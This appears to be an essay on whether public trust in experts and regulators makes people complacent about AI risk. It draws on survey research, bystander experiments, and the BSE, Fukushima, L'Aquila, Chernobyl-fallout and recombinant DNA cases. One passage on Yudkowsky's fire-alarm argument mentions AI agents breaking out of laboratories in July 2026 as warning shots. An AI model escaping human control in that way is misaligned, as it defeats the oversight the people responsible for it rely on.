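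Even a strong correlation would not show that trust affects perceived risk. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared two explanations using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. In the causal chain account, trusting regulators leads people to see less risk and more benefit, and so to find the food acceptable. In the associationist view, people's general attitude to GM food shapes their opinions of its risks, benefits and regulators. The results favoured the associationist view. "Affect", a general feeling that something is good or bad, accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust in regulators was a sign that people accepted GM food rather than the reason they accepted it.

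Whether trust shapes attitudes toward AI or the reverse matters for the claim that people are complacent because they think experts are handling AI risk. If trust shapes attitudes, people who learn that nobody has the problem under control should become more worried. If attitudes shape trust, an enthusiast may say that AI companies are trustworthy mainly because he enjoys their products, and evidence against the companies may change his opinion of them without making him more afraid of AI. Both could be true to some extent, with trust and attitudes reinforcing each other.

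An experiment could test whether trust or attitude toward the technology comes first. Researchers could describe an invented technology, so that nobody already has an opinion of it. For some participants, chosen at random, they would vary the regulator's values or past performance, keep the description of the technology the same, and measure perceived risk. For the others, they would keep the regulator the same, vary how useful and pleasant the technology sounds, and measure trust. If changing the regulator affects perceived risk but changing the technology doesn't affect trust, trust comes first. If the reverse happens, attitude comes first. The weakness is that people may react differently to a paragraph about an imaginary machine than to a technology they use every day.

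Surveys that follow the same people over time avoid that problem. According to Pauer and colleagues, one such survey found that trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. Since the trust came first, the accident cannot have caused it. But people who already liked nuclear power may have both trusted its managers and stayed calm, so researchers would also need to measure attitudes to nuclear power at the start and check whether trust still predicted a later change in perceived risk.

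Researchers could also look for events that change trust without changing the technology. Donald Trump's return to the presidency is a rough example, because Democrats then lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI while Republicans gained some. If trust affects perceived risk, Democrats' fear of AI should have grown compared with Republicans'. But this comparison assumes the new government affected people's fears only through their trust in it. The government also changed AI policy, so Democrats may have had grounds to think the danger itself had increased.

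### Studies of attitudes to AI

An early attempt to model attitudes to AI had the same difficulty. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course. The surveys took place in April and May 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. They used a structural equation model, in which researchers specify which attitudes they think influence others, then use the survey answers to estimate how strong each influence is. In their model, perceived benefit influenced whether the public supported using AI but not whether it supported governing AI. Cultural values, such as individualism and scepticism about technology, were also important.

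The survey answers cannot show whether the influences run in the direction the researchers assumed because, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge, models that assume different directions can fit the same data equally well. Their measure of scepticism also combined attitudes to technology with distrust of its makers. One of its four statements was that new technologies are more about profits than about improving people's lives, while another was that the respondent felt uncomfortable about new technologies. A person who agreed with both might distrust companies because they dislike technology, or the reverse.

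*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used Slovic's methods to compare 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from AI creating jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

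| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and generally thought the scenarios more likely. But they thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. The averages mean little because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose.

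Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the two groups weighed risk differently. They estimated how each person's overall rating depended on the other two:

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it about a third as much. The public viewed AI more negatively because it saw more risk and less benefit than experts did, not because of this difference in weighting. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's equation raises the public's overall value rating by about 20 points, to about 0, which is slightly higher than the experts' own −4. Benefit accounts for about 14 of those points and risk for about 6.

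Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts, the correlation was only −0.30. This fits the idea that lay people judge AI largely by a general feeling about it, as Poortinga and Pidgeon found with GM food, while experts are more inclined to think something can be both useful and dangerous. But more knowledge does not always make people calmer. Lee and others (2024), cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI.

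The two groups differed in more than expertise. The experts were mostly men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and by writing to authors. Only 57 of the 119 people in the expert group described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest claimed to be well informed or to have basic knowledge.

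The study did not measure trust in the people managing AI's risks, so it cannot show whether trust stands in for knowledge. Researchers could repeat Siegrist and Cvetkovich's test on AI by adding questions to this study's design about how much people know about each scenario and how far they trust those responsible for it. The results could show whether trust matters more for a remote danger, such as loss of control, than for an everyday one, such as a chatbot's mistakes.

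## Does feeling out of one's depth increase trust in authorities?

A few small experiments from around 2010 suggest that when people feel that an issue is beyond them, they trust the government more to deal with it and would rather not hear bad news about it. If the same is true of AI, the belief that experts are handling the risk may partly be a way of coping. But nobody appears to have repeated these experiments directly or tried them with AI. The closest AI study found that people trusted the government less when they learned that its AI was hard to understand.

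### The proposed chain

Shepherd and Kay began *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012) with the puzzle of why people who worry about an issue don't always learn more about it. In one survey they cite, 89% of respondents worried about rising fuel costs, but nearly 40% could not name a fossil fuel.

Shepherd and Kay proposed a chain of reactions to explain why people often don't learn about important issues. People who feel ignorant about such an issue feel unable to deal with it, and therefore dependent on the government. Depending on someone incompetent is uncomfortable, so they come to trust the government more. They then avoid information that might disturb this trust, and so stay ignorant. In this account ignorance creates trust, whereas in the research on pesticides and other hazards, people used trust they already had to judge a danger they knew little about.

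According to system justification theory, depending on an authority can lead people to trust it, even though it gives them more reason to scrutinise it, because people want to see the institutions they live under as legitimate. Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* lists four conditions that strengthen this motive: a threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to leave it, and little control over one's own life. In one experiment, students reminded of their dependence on their university defended a funding policy if it came from the university but not if it came from the government. Students reminded of their dependence on the government did the opposite.

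Compensatory control theory, which Kay helped develop, is about the last of these conditions. According to the theory, people who feel they have little control take comfort in believing that something else, such as a government or a god, is in control.

### The five studies

In Study 1, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental energy sources in either simple language or technical jargon, then rated how much they trusted the responsible government bodies to manage them. Study 2 repeated this with 46 students and a biofuel, and added a measure of dependence. Students rated how well various pictures represented the relationship between the public and the government. Some of the pictures showed one character depending on another.

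Study 5 tested the whole chain on 58 members of the Canadian public in spring 2010, during the economic downturn. Each person read either a simple or a complex account of how the economy works, then ticked which of 18 steps, such as growing food or babysitting, they could take to get through the recession. Ticking fewer steps counted as feeling more helpless. The table shows the averages from these three studies. Scales run from 1 to 9 unless stated otherwise, and the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if complexity had no effect.

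| Study | Measure | Simple account | Complex account | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust in government to manage the energy sources | 5.39 | 6.31 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Public's dependence on government | 4.28 | 5.13 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Trust in government to manage the biofuel | 4.53 | 5.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Support for politicians having the final say on energy | 3.37 | 4.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Steps people could take themselves (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 | 0.01 |
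| 5 | Dependence on government | 3.64 | 4.83 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Trust in government to manage the economy | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.01 |
| 5 | Wish to avoid news about the economy (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.01 |

Readers of the complex accounts trusted the government more in all three studies. In Study 2, students who read the jargon were also more willing to let politicians rather than scientists make the final decisions, which suggests that jargon doesn't simply make a technology seem to be in the hands of clever scientists. Their average of 4.17 was still below the midpoint of the scale, so they were less opposed to politicians deciding but did not favour it.

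Studies 3 and 4 were about avoiding information. In Study 3, 163 Americans rated how complex they found the management of energy resources, then read that the United States had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. Among those told 40 years, people who found the subject more complex were more inclined to avoid learning about a shortage (a standardised slope of 0.41). Among those told 240 years, the slope was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Shepherd and Kay concluded that people avoid a complex problem when it is urgent, which is when they most need to know about it. They treated the difference between the two slopes as significant, but their test statistic of 1.95 gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

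In Study 4, 197 Americans read a simple or complex account of the economy in early 2011, then rated how much they wanted to read various articles based on their titles. Among the people most affected by the recession, those who read the complex account were less interested in articles with negative or vague titles than those who read the simple one. They were just as interested in articles with positive titles, so they weren't just tired of a difficult subject. In a separate test, 62 people had rated the negative titles most likely to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy (4.80 out of 9, against 3.46 for vague titles and 3.03 for positive ones).

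This fits the idea that people were protecting their faith in the government, but they may have been avoiding bad news. Neither Study 3 nor Study 4 measured trust. The complex account had the opposite effect on people who felt less affected by the recession, making them more interested in the negative articles.

### How far the results can be trusted

The samples were so small that the consistent results are themselves a little surprising. Even if the true effect on trust were as large as the one in Study 1, a study of 48 people would have only about a 54% chance of finding a significant difference. The equivalent chances for Studies 2 and 5 are about 52% and 80%. The chance that all three would succeed is then

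0.54 × 0.52 × 0.80 ≈ 0.22,

or a little over one in five. Shepherd and Kay may have been lucky. It is also possible that similar studies failed and never appeared in print, in which case the true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

The later links in the chain have weaker support than the first because Shepherd and Kay varied only how complex the subject seemed. The evidence for the later links in Study 5 is correlational. People who felt more dependent also trusted the government more, and people who trusted it more were keener to avoid economic news. The chain fitted the answers better than two alternative orders. However, its error of approximation, a standard measure of how badly a model fits, was 0.12, and researchers usually want less than 0.08.

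Shepherd and Kay (2014) also reported support for the last link in *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters*. In studies of the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill, people who saw the government as competent and able to act were less inclined to learn about the crisis.

In a much larger survey, Pauer and colleagues found that people who felt they knew more about 33 hazards had slightly more confidence in the authorities (a correlation of 0.06). If ignorance were a major source of trust, one would expect them to have less. People who felt more personal control also had more confidence in the authorities (0.27), although compensatory control theory might lead one to expect the opposite. These correlations don't refute the chain, because trusting the authorities may itself make people feel that a hazard is under control. But they do suggest that other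 influences on trust, such as people's general attitude to authority, outweigh any effect of feeling ignorant.

### A failed replication of a related effect

Researchers have tested compensatory control theory more thoroughly on belief in God. In 2008, Kay and colleagues reported that people believed more strongly in a controlling God after recalling a pleasant event they had no control over than after recalling one they had controlled. The original groups had only nine people each.

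*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 829 Dutch and American adults. Kay was a co-author, and reviewers agreed to the analysis in advance. On a seven-point scale, Americans who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 3.37 for belief in a controlling God, against 3.20 for those who recalled a controllable one. The Dutch averages were 2.55 and 2.76, the opposite of the predicted direction. The American results were about 11 times more likely if the task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and the Dutch results were five times more likely.

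However, the experiment was a poor test of the theory because the task did not make people feel less in control of their lives. One participant recalled a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which is unlikely to feel threatening. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) found that such tasks bring back memories that differ in many ways besides control, such as how emotional they are. The experiment's American participants who felt less control over their lives did believe more strongly in a controlling God, but the correlation was weak, and there was none among the Dutch.

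The failed replication is even weaker evidence about trust in government. None of the replication attempts that Bukowski and colleagues list measured it. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a database of replications, records only the experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues as a repeat of the 2008 work. Shepherd and Kay also used a different method, which did change how people felt. In their Study 1, the jargon reduced students' sense of understanding from 5.24 to 3.28 on a nine-point scale. The failed replication therefore casts more doubt on the theory they used to explain their results than on the results themselves.

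### The closest test with AI

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people in the United Kingdom react to the government's use of AI. The 1,198 participants each read randomly varied descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Average trust in government was 3.71 when AI was presented as doing routine work and bringing benefits, compared with 3.21 when human officials did the work. When the description also presented the AI as opaque and a privacy concern, trust fell below the level for human officials. People's sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

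This result can be reconciled with Shepherd and Kay, even though people who learned about something hard to understand trusted the government less, because thinking "I don't understand this" is different from thinking "nobody understands this". A student who struggles with a page of jargon can assume that the author understood it. Participants in the British study learned that officials might not understand the system either, which gave them a good reason to doubt that anyone was in control.

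AI could produce either reaction. Its developers admit that they don't fully understand their models, but many people mistakenly think that programmers wrote the rules AI follows. Those people may find AI baffling and still assume that its makers understand it, so they are the most likely to go from feeling out of their depth to trusting authorities, as Shepherd and Kay describe.

An experiment could test this by randomly giving people one of three accurate accounts of how AI models work. One would be simple, one would be full of jargon, and one would explain what developers don't understand. Researchers would then measure trust in developers and regulators separately, and let participants choose real articles to read. If Shepherd and Kay are right, the jargon should increase trust. If the effect is half as large as in their first study, the researchers would need about 170 people in each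 group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Bystanders in a smoke-filled room

People may also leave a danger to others without trusting the authorities. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. 75% of students who were alone responded to the smoke, but only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it did. When three real students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even though it became thick enough to make them cough.

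If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, regardless of what the others did, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, so being together must have changed how the students behaved.

There are two main explanations for this. Each student may have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, or felt less obliged to act because somebody else could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Another experiment that Darley and Latané published in 1968 is better evidence of diffusion, because the participants could not see one another's reactions. Over an intercom, students heard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

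Later research broadly confirms that people are less likely to help when others are present. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined decades of experiments and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise them more quickly.

Members of the public differ from these bystanders in two ways. No student was in charge of fire safety, whereas governments appoint and pay regulators. Leaving a danger to competent regulators can be a sensible division of labour, as it is when people call the fire brigade instead of fighting a fire themselves. Any student could also have raised the alarm in a minute, but one citizen who writes to a legislator about AI will probably change nothing.

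Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be a greater danger among the risk managers. A developer might release a model expecting regulators to catch any serious problem, while the regulators rely on the developer's tests. An outside evaluator might assume that one of them will act on its findings. These organisations resemble the students more than the public does, because each could do something useful and can see that the others haven't.

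### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the smoke experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, which often rings for no reason. Yet people find it easier to leave when the alarm rings, because everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too. Grace (2021), replying to Yudkowsky, describes this as common knowledge that it is socially acceptable to act.

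Yudkowsky predicted that no single development would make it clear to everyone that it was time to worry about artificial general intelligence, so people who waited for one would wait too long.

The history of AI milestones gives his prediction some support. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people had proposed that AI would be close to general intelligence once it could play chess or Go, pass a Turing test, create art or drive a car. AI systems have now done all of these, but none led to wide agreement that general AI was near. The page distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. By this definition, the break-outs of July 2026 were warning shots. They showed that AI agents could cause trouble, but people had not agreed beforehand what such an event would mean or how to respond.

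One objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that people often act without an alarm. Opponents of local data centers have done so, though not mainly out of fear of catastrophe. People can also set up an alarm in advance, as they do when they install fire alarms in buildings. Some AI companies have tried this by setting thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic says it has met its threshold for faster AI research, but it wrote that threshold itself, and its policy does not cover how the public should respond.

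Embarrassment also explains less now than it did in 2017. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they want the government to keep AI under human control, so saying the same carries little social risk. But many people may not know how common their view is. Researchers could tell some worried people, chosen at random, how many others share their concern, and see whether they become more likely to act. If they don't, fear of looking foolish probably isn't what holds them back.

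### Where people already distrust the government

Shepherd and Kay's chain could still hold even though most Americans distrust their government over AI, because it predicts that trust will rise, not that it will be high. In Study 5, readers of the complex account trusted the government more than the others did, but their average of 4.94 was still just below the midpoint of the scale. Confusion about AI could similarly make people a little less distrustful than they would otherwise be.

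However, the effect may depend on whether people see the government as capable. *Compensatory Control Theory and Public Opinion on Nuclear Policy* (Anderson and Reedy, 2019) describes earlier research in which people who felt less in control put more faith in the political system, unless they had heard that it was unstable and could not keep order.

Feeling powerless may even turn people against such a government. Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues (2022), in *Political change as group-based control*, studied Spain after the 2008 financial crisis, which had left many people dissatisfied with their leaders. In their first study, 146 people read either that experts thought the crisis could be controlled, that experts thought it could not, or about sport. Those told it could not be controlled supported the political system less than those told it could (2.93 against 3.31 on a seven-point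 scale). They also gave the Partido Popular, the traditional conservative party then in government, an average of 10 points out of 100, compared with 23 from those told the crisis could be controlled.

Rodríguez-López and colleagues suggest that people who lack personal control try to regain it as a group, for instance by rejecting leaders who seem unable to act. Low control reduced support for the main traditional conservative party in four of their five studies in Spain and France. But the texts in the first study did not significantly change how much control people felt over their lives, and neither group differed significantly from people who read about sport. People told that a crisis is uncontrollable may also simply conclude that their government is failing.

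In the United States, party loyalty seems to affect trust in the government's handling of AI more than any need for reassurance does. Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI after Trump returned to office, although AI had not become any easier to understand.

People who have given up on politicians might trust science instead. Anderson and Reedy describe experiments in which reading messages that affirmed scientific and technological progress made people less inclined to recycle or otherwise help the environment. Messages suggesting that progress was slow had the opposite effect. People may likewise feel that AI risk needs no action from them because researchers will solve it. To test the chain for AI, researchers would therefore also have to ask people whether they expect scientists to find a technical solution in time.

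## Were people right to rely on experts over earlier technologies?

Relying on experts to manage earlier dangers sometimes served people well and sometimes failed them badly. In Britain, Japan and Italy, officials told the public that a danger was remote or absent, on much weaker evidence than their message implied. With genetic engineering in the 1970s and the Year 2000 computer fault, experts raised the alarm themselves and acted before anyone was seriously harmed, and many people later concluded that there had never been much danger. These cases are too few and too famous to show how often experts deserve the public's reliance, but they show how that reliance can go wrong.

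### British beef

In November 1986, British government scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, which slowly destroys a cow's brain. Cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in 1988. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

In February 1989, a small group of scientists consulted by the government and led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. They reasoned mainly by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep from which BSE seemed to have come. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm. But the group had no direct evidence about BSE in people, and warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong.

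Officials tended to repeat the conclusion without the warning. In May 1990 a cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might pass between species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told parliament that ten people had developed a new form of the fatal brain disease CJD, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely cause.

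A public inquiry into mad cow disease, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had followed a policy of "sedation" but had not deliberately lied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. Ministers sincerely thought the risk was remote and feared that the public would overreact. The newspaper also mentions a wish to protect beef exports, but Phillips rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers at consumers' expense.

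The reassurance also misled people whose job was to reduce the risk. In November 1989 the government had banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food. Many of those who had to apply the ban thought it was hardly necessary and applied it carelessly. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses.

The new form of CJD has killed 178 people in Britain, or about three in every million, so the risk to any one person turned out to be remote. But officials had treated a provisional opinion as an established fact. Nobody had the evidence in 1990 to call the risk remote, and for years after 1996 scientists could not rule out many thousands of deaths.

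Beef sales fell by about 40% right after the announcement. Shoppers could easily buy chicken instead, so by O'Neill's standard their earlier purchases were reasonable evidence that they had believed the beef was safe. The fall is harder to interpret, because people who stopped eating beef might have either lost faith in the government or believed its latest statement. Phillips concluded that the public felt betrayed. In a parliamentary debate on his findings, one member said that farmers and the families of CJD victims felt "bitterly betrayed" because nobody in office at the time had apologised or explained (Hansard, 2001).

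### The safety myth in Japan

For decades, Japanese officials and power companies assured the public that nuclear power plants were safe. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and cut power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident, and it held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed evacuees and workers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that the accident was "profoundly manmade" and that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it.

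The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant's grounds could cut off all its electricity. The reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated the figure as hypothetical and asked for more research. The 2011 wave reached about 15 metres.

The regulator could have demanded better defences. But it was part of the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power, and the commission described the regulator's relationship with TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning it served the company it was supposed to control. In a passage that beSpacific's *Report* reproduces, the commission traced the accident to organisations and rules rather than to any individual's incompetence. The people in charge knew enough and had the legal authority to act, but they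 had reasons not to.

A separate, privately organised investigation blamed "the trap of the absolute safety myth" for the plant's poor preparation, as International House of Japan (2026) recounts in a ten-year review of the accident. Reassurance that began as a way to win public support had made the danger greater, because a company that has said a severe accident cannot happen finds it awkward to add new protections or rehearse an evacuation. Either would suggest that an accident is possible. In 2010, for example, officials in Niigata, another region with a nuclear plant, planned a drill for a hypothetical earthquake that damages the plant. The national regulator advised that this would cause residents unnecessary anxiety, so the officials rehearsed for heavy snow instead.

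In his foreword, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that this let the people responsible off too lightly. The Onagawa plant supports his objection. Another Japanese company had built it on higher ground, and it survived a tsunami of about 13 metres although it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was.

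The public had not fully believed the myth. In a 2009 survey by Japan's Cabinet Office, about 54% of respondents felt uneasy about nuclear power and 42% felt it was safe, yet about 60% wanted more of it, so many people must have supported nuclear power without feeling it was safe. After the accident, the Pew Research Center found that the share who wanted Japan to rely less on nuclear power rose from 44% in spring 2011 to 70% a year later. Most of the change came after the first shock, as people learned how the government and TEPCO had behaved. Japan set up a more independent regulator in 2012, but International House of Japan warns that a new safety myth has since emerged.

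### The tremors at L'Aquila

The 2009 earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila is a useful comparison, even though it was a natural hazard, because the experts had no technology or industry to defend. They controlled almost nothing except what they told the public.

Small tremors had been shaking the area since January. According to EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015), a local man who was not a scientist began issuing earthquake predictions, which alarmed many residents. On 31 March the Civil Protection Department, the government body that handles disasters, brought its scientific advisers to the city for a meeting of the Major Risks Commission.

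Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a reporter that scientists had assured him the situation was good because of a "continuous discharge of energy". When the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of red wine, he agreed. KQED reports that the interview was on the news the same day as the commission's briefing.

The idea that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy is a common mistake. An earthquake releases about 10^1.5, or 32, times as much energy as one that is a whole magnitude weaker. The earthquake that followed had a magnitude of 6.3. To release as much energy through tremors of magnitude 3 would take

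10^(1.5 × (6.3 − 3)) = 10^4.95 ≈ 89,000

of them. A swarm of tremors in fact makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though it usually remains improbable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the normal chance of a major earthquake in a given week is 1 in 100,000 and that a swarm makes it 100 times as likely. The chance is then 1 in 1,000. A scientist could truthfully call the earthquake very unlikely, and a family in an old stone house could sensibly decide to sleep in the car. The scientists at the meeting did say that they could not rule out a major earthquake, but residents heard the message about energy and wine.

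The earthquake struck on 6 April, killing 309 people and displacing 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014). Many families in the area had traditionally gone outdoors after tremors. Some survivors said their relatives had stayed inside because of the reassurances. If they are right, this is strong evidence of trust by O'Neill's standard, because their relatives knew of an alternative and gave it up.

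Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. They accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public, Eos explains, though many people abroad believed the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, sentenced all seven to six years in prison. He held that they had uncritically taken part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection, Physics World reports.

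On appeal, the defence argued that nobody had clearly shown that the meeting affected the victims' behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In November 2014 the appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The courts thus distinguished the scientists' advice from the official's version of it.

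Scientists were happier with the appeal verdict than residents were. People in the courtroom shouted "Shame!", while the president of Italy's seismology institute said the verdict had restored the credibility of the country's whole scientific community.

The convictions may also have made officials more willing to issue warnings. In January 2013, while the convictions still stood, the authorities passed on an alert about possible tremors in Garfagnana, Tuscany, and thousands of people spent the night outdoors. No major earthquake came that night. A few such nights are worth it to avoid another L'Aquila, but people might stop responding if officials issued alerts every month.

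### Sheep farmers who kept quiet

People may also go along with experts for years without believing them, because they depend on those experts. Brian Wynne described such "as-if" trust among people living near Cumbria's nuclear industry. He also interviewed sheep farmers in the Cumbrian hills after rain dropped radioactive caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident on their land. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, he uses the farmers' experience to study how people judge experts they cannot check.

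Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects of the Chernobyl fallout as negligible. Six weeks later, on 20 June 1986, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria. It said the ban would last about three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. Across Britain, the restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

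The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. On clay, sheep would eat the contaminated grass once and the danger would soon pass. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. It passed from the soil into the grass, from the grass into the sheep, and back to the soil.

Farmers who took the scientists' advice to hold on to their lambs lost money when the contamination did not fall. They also found that the experts knew little about their work. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which they don't eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when confined, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the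 reason the farmers had given.

The farmers were good at noticing how uncertain the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the inspector tested them again. This made the farmers doubt official statements that gave no hint of such variation.

Many farmers privately suspected that much of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex nearby, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination and the authorities had concealed its extent. Scientists said that they could tell the two sources apart by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in about two years and caesium-137 in about thirty, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as the material ages. It was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. After t years it would be

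2 × 2^(t/2 − t/30),

which reaches about 10 to 1, the ratio typical of Sellafield's older material, after five years. This was a sound method, but the scientists overstated what it had shown. They later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, with the rest from weapons tests, the 1957 fire and other sources. The farmers were therefore partly right, although some of their own evidence was poor. One thought the worst contamination lay where steam from Sellafield's cooling towers met the hills.

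Few farmers said this in public. They had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and felt they could not win an argument with scientists. One said, "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas." Wynne concluded that a seemingly sudden collapse of trust may be only a small change in people who were ambivalent all along. He also thought an efficient attitude survey might well have recorded these farmers as "don't knows".

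Wynne argued that the farmers were defending their social identity in the conflict, because they felt the scientists were belittling their expertise and way of life. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubted whether this added much to the story. A simpler explanation is that the scientists had been wrong several times and had not admitted it, which would make anyone suspicious. Wynne's interviews also cannot show how common the farmers' attitude was.

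### Genetic engineering and the Cambridge dispute

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They hoped to use it to make medicines such as insulin, but some feared they might accidentally create new diseases.

Researchers working with recombinant DNA raised the alarm about its risks themselves. After discussions at a 1973 conference, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft rules, and an international meeting, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Researchers observed the halt although no law required it. In February 1975, some 150 people, most of them American scientists, met at Asilomar in California with 16 journalists present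 (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger.

The NIH turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would seldom survive outside the laboratory. The standard for one class allowed no more than one in 100 million to pass on the inserted DNA under natural conditions. If someone spilled ten billion such bacteria, up to 100 might still pass it on, so the guidelines combined biological and physical barriers.

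The scientists did not know how dangerous recombinant DNA research was, and said so. But they had also largely decided who would assess the danger and which issues would be considered. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The people drafting the precautions were often the ones who wanted to do the experiments, and the NIH guidelines were binding only on researchers the agency funded.

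When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, scientists argued against one another at crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why residents should bear a risk they had not accepted. The city council asked for a temporary halt to such work and appointed a board of local residents, most of whom had no training in the subject. The board heard about 100 hours of evidence from both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with some additional safeguards, and the city made the safeguards law the following month.

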